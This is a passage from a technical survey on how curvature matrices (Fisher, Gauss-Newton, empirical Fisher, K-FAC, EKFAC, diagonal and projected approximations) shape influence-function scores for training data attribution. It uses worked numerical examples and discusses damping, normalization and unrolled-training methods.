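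This requirement is much stronger than consistency under reparameterization, which every metric can satisfy. But the theorem concerns distributions, and a network has a different one for every input, so we have to choose how much each input counts to get a matrix on the weights. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) considers three ways to define a metric for such conditional models. One yields a product of Fisher metrics, one per input, scaled by an input distribution that the user specifies. *An Extended Cencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (2012) proves that a Chentsov-style set of requirements for conditional models allows a family of metrics, of which the Fisher metric is the simplest.

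The choice of inputs can change the Fisher matrix a lot. Suppose a yes-or-no model has one weight for questions about law and another for questions about chess, both equal to zero. If a fraction $q$ of the inputs are about law, then $F = \mathrm{diag}(0.25q,\ 0.25(1-q))$. The two weights have equal curvature when the inputs are evenly split, but the law weight's curvature is 99 times as large when 99% of the inputs are about law. Both matrices are Fisher matrices, and Chentsov's theorem doesn't determine which is right. The distribution of inputs used for this average is called the *reference distribution*, and any result that depends on the Fisher matrix may depend on it too.

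The formula also ignores what the outcomes mean. If "Lyon" and "banana" are equally probable next words, moving 1% of the probability from "Paris" to either one is a change of the same length. One might reasonably want a metric that distinguishes the two changes, but such a metric would not have Chentsov's invariance.

The Fisher matrix of a large network is singular, so people usually damp it. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the damped matrix no longer comes from a metric on distributions. Chentsov's theorem therefore supports the undamped matrix, which people rarely invert.

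### The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian

The curvature in the Hessian comes from two places. The loss curves as a function of the network's outputs, and the outputs curve as functions of the weights. Let $f$ be the vector of outputs and $J_f$ its matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights. For a single example, the chain rule gives

$$H = \underbrace{J_f^\top\,(\nabla_f^2 L)\,J_f}_{\text{GGN}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j}\,\nabla^2 f_j}_{\text{residual}},$$

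and the full matrices average this over the training set. When the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is for squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models), the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) never has negative curvature. The residual can have either sign.

The difference can be drastic. Take the network $f = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ at $(a, c) = (1, 1)$, with one training input $x = 1$, a target of 3 and half the squared error as the loss. The output is 1, so the error is $-2$, and

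$$\text{GGN} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{residual} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The GGN has curvature along $(1, 1)$ and none along $(1, -1)$, while the Hessian has the reverse. If the target were 1, the two matrices would be equal because the error would be zero.

This small network also shows that the Hessian and the GGN can differ in a ReLU network even where the Hessian exists. The output contains the product of $a$ and $c$, and a product of weights from two layers has curvature even if the units have none. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* incorrectly states that the two matrices coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists, on the grounds that each ReLU unit is piecewise linear. *Better Hessians Matter* gives the same kind of two-layer counterexample. The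 two matrices do agree within each layer, as the diagonal entries do here.

The residual is zero if the loss has zero slope in the outputs on every training example. A minimum doesn't guarantee this, because the per-example gradients there only have to sum to zero. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the Hessian and the GGN by a quantity that goes to zero as these slopes do. The residual is also small if the outputs are nearly linear in the weights, as is approximately true of some very wide networks during training.

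Language models don't meet the first condition, because the next word of a text is often uncertain, but their residual may still be small. With cross-entropy, the slope for each word is the model's probability for it, minus 1 if it was the actual next word. If the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, these slopes average to zero over many continuations of the same text, and so does the residual. How close the averages are to zero depends on how well calibrated the model is.

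The GGN depends on which part of the computation counts as the network and which as the loss. For the yes-or-no model at $w = 2$ with the answer "yes", taking $w$ as the network's output gives a GGN of 0.105, which is the true second derivative. Taking the probability as the output gives 0.014. The standard convention takes the raw scores as the output and counts the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, as part of the loss. Then the curvature of cross-entropy in the outputs is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. This curvature doesn't depend on the correct answer, so averaging over answers sampled from the model changes nothing, and the GGN equals the Fisher matrix. The same holds for squared error if the prediction is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

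### Sampled labels and actual labels

The average in the Fisher matrix uses answers that the model itself generates. Much software uses the training labels instead, which gives the *empirical Fisher*:

$$\tilde F = \frac1N\sum_n \nabla\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n)^\top.$$

Despite its name, it isn't a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the labels come from the wrong distribution. (Statisticians confuse matters by using "empirical Fisher" for the ordinary Fisher matrix with an average over training inputs.)

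*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* gives a one-weight example in which the model predicts $\theta$ and the only target is 0. The true curvature and the Fisher matrix are both 1 everywhere, but the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which goes to zero as the model approaches the target. Kunstner and colleagues show that, in general, when a model fits all its training data, the individual gradients go to zero and so does the empirical Fisher, while the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian.

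Using the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian for attribution can inflate the scores of examples that the model already fits well. Suppose one weight predicts two examples with errors of 1 and −1, and a second weight predicts two others with errors of 0.1 and −0.1. The weights are at a minimum, and the Hessian, summed over the four examples, is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$. For a query with gradient $(1, 1)$, the example with error 1 scores 0.5 and the one with error 0.1 scores 0.05. The summed empirical Fisher is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.02)$, which leaves the first score at 0.5 but raises the second to 5, so the example with a tenth of the influence appears to have ten times as much.

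The empirical Fisher converges to the Fisher matrix at a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Its defenders cite this convergence for models that fit well, but Kunstner and colleagues doubt that deep networks meet both conditions. High accuracy doesn't show that a model can represent the true distribution. In their logistic regression demonstrations, the empirical Fisher was a poor approximation for models with at least 85% accuracy and a good one for a correctly specified model with 73%. When used to precondition gradient steps, it worked well on one standard dataset but produced steps almost opposite to the natural gradient on another.

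They acknowledge that methods based on the empirical Fisher often train networks well, and suggest this is because it measures gradient noise, which is useful to an optimizer for reasons unrelated to curvature. But that gives little reason to use it to predict the effect of removing a training example. It doesn't save computation either, because sampling one label per input gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix for the same amount of computation.

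Invariance can't detect the problem either, since the empirical Fisher transforms like a metric too.

### Dropping the links between layers

For a network with $n$ weights, the GGN has $n^2$ entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so nobody does this for a large model. Iterative solvers instead approximate the inverse using products of the GGN with vectors, which can be computed without forming the full matrix. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the solver most often used for influence functions can need thousands of steps. They cut this to hundreds by starting from an approximation that takes less computation.

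K-FAC and EKFAC first keep one block of the GGN for each layer and set the entries between layers to zero. Those entries measure how similarly changes to two layers affect the outputs. In the network $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ with $(a, c) = (1, 1)$, the change $(1, -1)$ follows the ReLU's scaling symmetry, so the full GGN gives it zero length. The layer blocks form $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$, which gives the same change a squared length of 2. Block approximations therefore don't account for changes in one layer that cancel changes in another.

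*Better Hessians Matter* cites a theoretical result that, at random initialization, the links between blocks become relatively small as the number of classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, found that in a small digit classifier the blocks approximated their version of the Fisher matrix rather badly but approximated its *inverse* reasonably well. This is also encouraging, because influence scores use the inverse.

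### K-FAC and EKFAC

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block alone has about 280 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse developed for training, replaces those entries with about 34 million numbers. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists pruning, model merging and influence functions among K-FAC's later uses.

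Let $h$ be the layer's vector of inputs on some example, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, before any nonlinearity. The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is the product $h_i\delta_j$. The exact block averages products of such products, and K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[hh^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = A\otimes B.$$

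The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of $A\otimes B$ is $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$, so one only has to invert $A$ and $B$, which are both 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

Under K-FAC, the squared length of a weight change is the average squared change in the layer's own outputs, with each output direction weighted by the network's *average* sensitivity to it. The exact block uses the sensitivity on each example instead. Martens and Grosse credit this interpretation of K-FAC to Tom Heskes.

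A layer with a single weight shows what the averaging can do. Suppose there are two examples, with (activation, gradient) pairs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The weight's gradient is the product, which is 0 both times, so its true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared activation, 2, by the mean squared gradient, 2, and gets 4. Now change the pairs to $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$. The weight's gradients are 4 and 0, and its true curvature is $(16 + 0)/2 = 8$, but K-FAC still gets 4. (With labels sampled from the model, gradients average to zero. Adding a copy of each pair with the gradient's sign flipped achieves this without changing any of these numbers.)

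Martens and Grosse prove that the factorization's error comes only from third-order and higher statistics of the activations and gradients, so it would be zero if the activations and gradients were jointly Gaussian. In the middle four layers of their digit classifier, the errors over all pairs of weights summed to about 2,894, and the bound computed from those statistics was 4,135. They call the factorization a major approximation that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions, but defend it because it captures the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix.

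EKFAC corrects part of the error. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, start from the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$, which combine into a set of perpendicular directions $U = U_A\otimes U_B$ for the layer's weights. K-FAC assigns each direction the product of two eigenvalues. EKFAC makes another pass over the data and measures the mean squared gradient along each direction:

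$$G_{\text{EKFAC}} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,U^\top,\qquad s_k = \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top \nabla_W)_k^2\right],$$

where $\nabla_W$ is the layer's gradient written as a vector. In the one-weight layer there is only one direction, so EKFAC gets 0 and 8, both correct. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer it stores about 50 million numbers.

In larger layers, EKFAC still assumes that the gradients along different directions are uncorrelated. It corrects the lengths of K-FAC's axes but not their directions, so some error remains if the exact block's main axes point elsewhere. George and colleagues prove that EKFAC is never further from the exact block than K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They warn that this doesn't guarantee a better inverse. Overestimating a curvature by 0.09 barely changes its inverse if the true value is 100, but changes it from 100 to 10 if the true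 value is 0.01.

The name "EKFAC" doesn't specify which labels were used to compute the matrix. George and colleagues give pseudocode for the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels, and Kunstner and colleagues note that third parties have also reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher.

### The diagonal, the identity and random projections

Keeping only the diagonal of the GGN leaves one number per weight and ignores every correlation between weights. If two inputs to a unit are always equal, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount doesn't change the output, but the diagonal gives this change a positive length.

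The diagonal approximation is usually cruder than K-FAC, but it is exact for the one-weight layer, where K-FAC is not. So neither is always better. The diagonal keeps the exact curvature along each parameter's axis, but those axes are usually not the matrix's eigenvectors. K-FAC uses better axes but only estimates the curvature along them. The identity matrix is the crudest choice because it contains no curvature information, so using it gives plain gradient similarity.

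Some attribution methods take another route. They multiply every gradient by a random matrix $P$ that compresses it from $n$ numbers to $k$, then compute the second moments of the compressed gradients. If the original second moments are $G$, the resulting score for a training gradient $g$ and a query gradient $q$ is

$$(Pg)^\top\,(P G P^\top)^{-1}\,(Pq).$$

TRAK and LoGra, which Wang and colleagues mention, use projections of this general kind, either random or based on principal components. The correction includes links between layers, which the block methods discard, but it applies only within the $k$ compressed directions. If the gradients come from the training labels, $G$ is the empirical Fisher.

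In the earlier example, the curvature is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, the query gradient is $(1, 1)$, and the training gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. The exact scores are 2 and 0.1. Compressing to one number with $P = (1, 1)$ gives about 0.04 and 0.20, so the second example scores five times as high as the first, as it does under gradient similarity. This happens because, with $k = 1$, the correction divides both scores by the same number and can't reorder them. If $k = n$ and $P$ is invertible, the projection cancels and the method recovers the exact scores. Practical methods use a $k$ between 1 and $n$, usually far below $n$.

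### Which re-expressions of a layer change the score?

Each approximation also keeps a different part of the GGN's invariance. The table assumes $L$ layers, each with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, no damping, and invertible matrices. "Rotations" includes reflections.

| Matrix | Numbers stored | What it drops | Re-expressions that leave every score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GGN | $L^2d^4$ | The residual | Any smooth invertible map of all the weights |
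| Layer blocks | $Ld^4$ | Links between layers | Any such map within each layer |
| EKFAC | $3Ld^2$ | Links between eigenvector directions | Rotations of a layer's inputs and of its outputs |
| K-FAC | $2Ld^2$ | Dependence between activations and gradients | Any invertible linear map of a layer's inputs and of its outputs |
| Diagonal | $Ld^2$ | Links between weights | A separate map for each weight |
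| Identity | None | All curvature | Rotations of the whole weight vector |
| Projected second moments | $k^2$, plus $P$ | Everything outside $k$ directions | None for one draw of $P$; for Gaussian $P$, rotations leave the distribution of scores unchanged |

The K-FAC row comes from a theorem by Martens and Grosse. They replace a layer's inputs $h$ with $\Omega h$ and its outputs $s$ with $\Phi^{-1}s$, where $\Omega$ and $\Phi$ are any fixed invertible matrices, and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same function. Undamped K-FAC then makes equivalent updates. The inputs include a constant 1 for the bias, so $\Omega$ can shift them as well as mix them. Given equivalent starting weights, undamped K-FAC therefore trains a network the same way whether its units are logistic or tanh, and under any affine preprocessing of the data.

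This holds because the new factors are $\Omega A\Omega^\top$ and $\Phi^\top B\Phi$, so their Kronecker product follows the transformation rule for a metric. Martens and Grosse also show that an undamped K-FAC step equals an ordinary gradient step in a network whose activations and gradients have been transformed to have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations. K-FAC is therefore the Euclidean metric after a change of coordinates determined by the data.

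EKFAC partly relaxes K-FAC's assumption that a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. On 60% of examples the input is $(1, 0)$ and the output gradient is 1 or −1. On the other 40% the input is $(0, 1)$ and the gradient is 2 or −2. Both signs are equally likely. The exact block is $\mathrm{diag}(0.6, 1.6)$. The eigenvectors of $A$, the second-moment matrix of the inputs, lie along the axes, so EKFAC is exact, while K-FAC gives $\mathrm{diag}(1.32, 0.88)$.

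Now replace the first input with the sum of the two. The weights $(w_1, w_2)$ become $(w_1, w_2 - w_1)$, the inputs become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the output is the same as before. The relevant matrices are now

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{exact block} = \begin{pmatrix}2.2&1.6\\1.6&1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ point along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. EKFAC measures the curvature along them correctly, as 3.36 and 0.44, but discards a link of −0.72 between them. Here are the scores of two training examples, with original gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, for a query with original gradient $(1, 1)$:

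| Matrix | Original inputs | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block | 1.67 and 1.25 | 1.67 and 1.25 |
| EKFAC | 1.67 and 1.25 | 0.60 and 1.79 |
| K-FAC | 0.76 and 2.27 | 0.76 and 2.27 |
| Diagonal | 1.67 and 1.25 | 0.91 and 3.07 |
| Identity | 1 and 2 | 2 and 6 |

EKFAC ranks the examples correctly under one parameterization of the layer and incorrectly under the other. K-FAC gives the same wrong ranking under both, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

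George and colleagues' guarantee holds after the replacement. If we measure distance as the square root of the summed squared differences, EKFAC is 1.02 from the exact block and K-FAC is 1.25 from it. But if we convert both approximations back to the original inputs and measure again, EKFAC is 1.06 away and K-FAC is 1.02 away. The guarantee is about Euclidean distance and covers only the coordinates used for the calculation.

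The same issue arises in ReLU networks even when nobody has deliberately re-expressed them. Applying the scaling symmetry to a single neuron leaves K-FAC scores unchanged, as a special case of the theorem, but it generally changes EKFAC scores unless every neuron in the layer is scaled by the same factor.

K-FAC's advantage is weaker in practice, since Martens and Grosse consider damping essential for making such methods work. As *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) notes, adding a multiple of the identity breaks the Kronecker structure. A common workaround damps each factor separately, which gives

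$$(A+\gamma I)\otimes(B+\gamma I) = A\otimes B + \gamma\,(A\otimes I) + \gamma\,(I\otimes B) + \gamma^2 I.$$

This adds more than a multiple of the identity, and the extra amount varies by direction. Ordinary damping is still possible if we compute the eigenvectors first, but neither form of damping preserves the invariance. In the two-input layer, adding 1 to every eigenvalue of K-FAC gives scores of 0.43 and 1.06 with the original inputs, and 0.55 and 1.65 after the replacement.

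## What question does an influence score answer under each choice of metric?

An influence score predicts the effect of giving one training example less weight, which depends on how the model responds. The model might be retrained to a new minimum, trained for only a few more steps, or changed while its other outputs stay nearly fixed. The matrix between the two gradients encodes one of these responses, so scores that use different matrices can differ and both be correct.

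### Retraining to a new minimum

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples and $\theta^*$ its minimum. Downweighting an example $z$ by $\epsilon$ changes the objective to $J(\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and $\epsilon = 1/N$ removes the example. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

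This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the result is $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Multiplying by $1/N$ and by the query's gradient gives the classical influence score.

The first assumption is a unique minimum. If the Hessian is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $\theta(\epsilon)$ exists, varies smoothly, and is the only minimum near $\theta^*$. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, there is no other minimum, so retraining must reach this one from any starting point. The second assumption is that training has converged, because the derivation sets the gradient of $J$ to zero at $\theta^*$.

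The third assumption is that the reweighting is small, since the formula extrapolates linearly from the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to $N$ values by squared error, so the fitted value $\theta^*$ is their mean. Removing the value $x$ shifts the mean by $(\theta^* - x)/(N-1)$, while the influence formula gives $(\theta^* - x)/N$. The prediction is 10% too small with ten values and 0.1% too small with a thousand. Removing half the values at once shifts the mean by twice the predicted amount.

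Regularized logistic regression can meet these conditions, but neural networks usually don't. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from random weights can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
- Damping holds the new weights near the old ones, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
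- Training often stops before the gradient is zero, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software solves the linear system only approximately.

They measured each part on models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer, deleting one random example at a time. In the neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. Those three are differences in what "removing an example" means, so better numerical methods wouldn't eliminate them.

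### Holding the outputs and the weights in place

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the problem that the practical formula does solve, and named its solution the *proximal Bregman response function*. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at the end of training, converged or not, and let $f_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on training example $i$. The response is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(f_i(\theta),\,f_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

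$D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*, the loss at the new outputs minus its linear approximation around the current outputs. For half the squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence from the current predictions to the new ones, which does not depend on the correct labels. So the first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data, the middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last term penalizes movement of the weights.

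With $\epsilon = 0$, the present weights are already the best solution, because both penalties are zero there. The derivation therefore no longer needs a converged model. It also produces the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) exactly. The residual part of the Hessian is proportional to the slope of the loss in the outputs, and the divergence has no slope at the present outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, checks the theorem's last condition, that the matrix is invertible, and any positive $\lambda$ guarantees this. The weights then shift at the rate

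$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

where $G$ is the GGN. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped GGN is exact for this problem, although people usually introduce it as a stand-in for the Hessian.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates for a small fully connected network trained on the MNIST digits with three kinds of ground truth. The correlation was −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.98 with the proximal response. For ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. The correlations with retraining are very uncertain because they rest on only 20 deletions per model, but for both networks they are far below the correlation with the proximal response.

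*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the damped formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and checked the estimates against the proximal response, but left open how well that response captures training. According to the paper, the response is local to the final weights, so it would probably miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's representations.

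The same reasoning gives a meaning to any other matrix in the formula. For a metric $M$, the weight change $d$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,d^\top M d - \epsilon\,d^\top\nabla L(z)$$

is $\epsilon M^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The metric sets the price of moving, and the score predicts what happens when the model raises its loss on $z$ at that price. With the Hessian at a minimum, the price is extra training loss. With the GGN, it is changed outputs on the reference distribution, and K-FAC and EKFAC estimate that price. With the empirical Fisher, it is the average squared change in the training examples' own losses, which makes it cheap to alter predictions that the model already fits well. With the identity, the price is distance between stored weights.

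### The second tie is Euclidean

The penalty $\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ treats all stored weights equally, so damping brings the Euclidean metric back into a score that otherwise depends on outputs. For example, the network $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ computes the same function at $(a,c)=(1,1)$ and at $(10, 0.1)$. Suppose it has one training example, with input 1 and target 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the damping is 1. The score for the example's effect on the output at input 1 is 0.67 at the first setting and 0.99 at the second. The penalty restrains the first network more because its weights have to move further to change its output by the same amount.

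The amount of damping can also affect which training example ranks higher. In the earlier example with curvature $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ and query gradient $(1,1)$, damping changes the scores of the two training examples as follows.

| Damping | Example with gradient $(2,0)$ | Example with gradient $(0,10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
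| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0091 |

The ranking flips at a damping of about 24. As $\lambda$ grows far beyond the largest curvature, $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$, and the score approaches gradient similarity divided by $\lambda$. The factor $1/\lambda$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Gradient similarity therefore describes a model that stays close to its present weights but has no penalty for changing its other outputs. According to *Steering by Influence*, the benefit of the curvature correction is that it favors influence specific to the behavior under study over directions that disturb the model broadly.

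Wang and colleagues point out that the usual iterative solver performs gradient descent on a quadratic problem, and that stopping it early acts as extra damping that no one explicitly set, mainly in directions of low curvature. The outputs constrain the weights least in these directions.

### Unit length and the optimizer's statistics

Some methods divide each gradient by its length before comparing it with the query's gradient. Suppose the query has gradient $(1,0)$, text A has gradient $(3,4)$ and text B has gradient $(0.3,0)$. Under gradient similarity, A scores 3 and B scores 0.3. With unit-length gradients, A scores 0.6 and B scores 1. B now ranks first because its gradient, though small, points in the same direction as the query's.

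Scaling each gradient to unit length removes information about how strongly the example pushed on the model. Doubling an example's weight in training doubles its gradient but leaves its normalized score unchanged, so normalization raises the scores of lightly weighted examples relative to heavily weighted ones. It also raises the relative scores of examples the model already fits well, since their gradients are small.

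The effect of normalization on short texts depends on whether the training loss sums or averages over tokens. If the gradients of individual tokens were independent and similar in size, the summed loss of a 900-token text would have a gradient about ten times as long as that of a 9-token text. Normalization would then raise the short text's score by a factor of ten relative to the long one's. If the loss averages over tokens, the long text has the shorter gradient, so normalization raises its score instead. Real token gradients aren't independent, so the factor will differ in practice.

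A normalized score is closer to the change in the query per unit of movement that an example causes, so it no longer predicts the effect of removing that example. Measuring the movement requires a metric. Dividing by the plain length of the gradient uses the Euclidean metric. If the method first multiplies each gradient by $G^{-1/2}$, the gradient's length becomes $\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1}g}$, which measures how far the example would move the model's outputs. The predicted effect of removing several examples is ordinarily the sum of their scores, but summing normalized scores doesn't predict this effect.

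Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) count gradient normalization among the heuristics for improving influence functions. Their open-source attribution library, Bergson, includes TrackStar, a method for large language models that compresses gradients, corrects them with an empirical Fisher matrix and the optimizer's second moments, and scales them to unit length.

The second moments come from the optimizer Adam, which keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient and divides its steps by $\sqrt v$. If $v$ is $(1,100)$ in the example from the table, a small Adam step on each training example changes the query in proportion to 2 and 1. Dividing both the query and training gradients by $\sqrt v$ before multiplying them gives 2 and 0.1. This second calculation applies Adam's correction twice, so it implies a stronger metric than Adam's, although both use $v$.

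When a further curvature correction follows, the second moments can cancel entirely. Let $V$ be the diagonal matrix of $v$ and $\tilde F$ the empirical Fisher. The rescaled gradients have second moments $V^{-1/2}\tilde F V^{-1/2}$, and correcting with the inverse of that matrix gives

$$(V^{-1/2}g)^\top\,(V^{-1/2}\tilde F V^{-1/2})^{-1}\,(V^{-1/2}q) = g^\top\tilde F^{-1}q.$$

The optimizer's statistics then affect the score only through compression and damping, which treat all directions equally in whatever coordinates are used. TrackStar compresses its gradients, so the rescaling still affects its scores.

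### Following the training run

*Unrolling* avoids the imaginary minimum and differentiates the training steps themselves. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced an approximate version called SOURCE. Suppose that downweighting an example slightly has already shifted the weights. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, the next gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that shift by $1-\eta\sigma$, and it adds a new shift if the example is in the batch. With constant curvature and a constant average gradient, $K$ steps add up to $\frac1N$ times the gradient, multiplied by

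$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}\;\approx\;\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This is nearly $1/\sigma$ in a direction of high curvature, as in the classical formula. In a flat direction it is $\eta K$, because training ends before the parameters can move further. The damped formula $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ behaves similarly if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, both formulas give 10 in a flat direction, and at a curvature of 0.1 they give 6.3 and 5, respectively.

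This gives damping a meaning we can check against the training records. Bae and colleagues set the damping to $10^{-8}$ for the ordinary influence functions in their comparison, to avoid numerical problems. By their formula, that corresponds to a billion steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

Curvature and gradients change during training, so SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats both as constant within each. It estimates them from saved checkpoints, using EKFAC for the curvature. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, a later segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies an earlier segment's contribution by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, almost nothing remains where the curvature is 1, but 99% remains where it is 0.001. A pretraining example can therefore keep its influence through fine-tuning in directions where the fine-tuning loss is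 nearly flat. The classical formula can't represent this effect because it ignores the order of training.

If the optimizer multiplies its gradients by a matrix $P$, the same derivation replaces the damping $\lambda I$ with $\lambda P^{-1}$. For Adam, $P^{-1}$ is roughly the diagonal matrix of $\sqrt v$, so the formula holds weights with large typical gradients more tightly. In the earlier model whose training data determine only the sum of two weights, a query on the first weight alone scored 0.5 under the Euclidean metric. If the optimizer takes steps four times as large in the first weight, the score approaches 0.8 as the damping shrinks. (EKFAC's eigenvectors don't combine easily with Adam's scaling, so the practical version of SOURCE uses a diagonal curvature estimate for part of this calculation.)

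*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly for one training run. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the batches, so the final model depends only on the weight of each example. The algorithm starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backward. At each step it reloads the saved state, records how the examples in that batch affected the query through that step, and passes the remaining sensitivity to the previous step. The state includes Adam's running averages, so the result covers each example's effect on the parameters and on the optimizer's metric, which SOURCE treats as fixed.

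MAGIC doesn't require choosing a metric, because the update rule already contains one. The result is still a derivative. Its predictions matched retraining almost perfectly when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, but less well when they removed 20%. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a tiny reweighting roughly doubles its effect, and standard procedures often aren't. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything that happened during those steps.

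*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such derivative covers every training example and gives a prediction for any subset of the data. But it covers only one query, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that it takes three to five times as much computation as training. *MathaMAGICal* adds that the sensitivity passed backward can overflow over a full run because nothing rescales it.

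### Many runs instead of one

Fixing the random seed makes the question precise but narrow, since another seed would have produced a different model from the same data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing a model from a distribution and ask how removing an example would change that distribution. The change might be in the average prediction, the variance, or the whole shape. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another made the retrained models disagree much more with each other but barely shifted the average, so a score for the average effect would rank that point low.

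This view also casts doubt on tests that remove one example and retrain. Removing one of many examples changes the distribution very little, so variation between seeds can hide an effect that the method predicted correctly.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a link between unrolling and influence functions that doesn't require convexity. Suppose stochastic gradient descent (SGD) settles at a local minimum under a decaying learning rate, and the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions there. Under some further conditions, the unrolled response approaches the pseudo-inverse formula plus a component in the flat directions. This component, which the pseudo-inverse sets to zero, can depend on the path training took.

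They tested how much this matters using a small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90%, and almost none of the query gradient lay in the flat directions. This is reassuring for queries that resemble the training data, but less so for unfamiliar ones.

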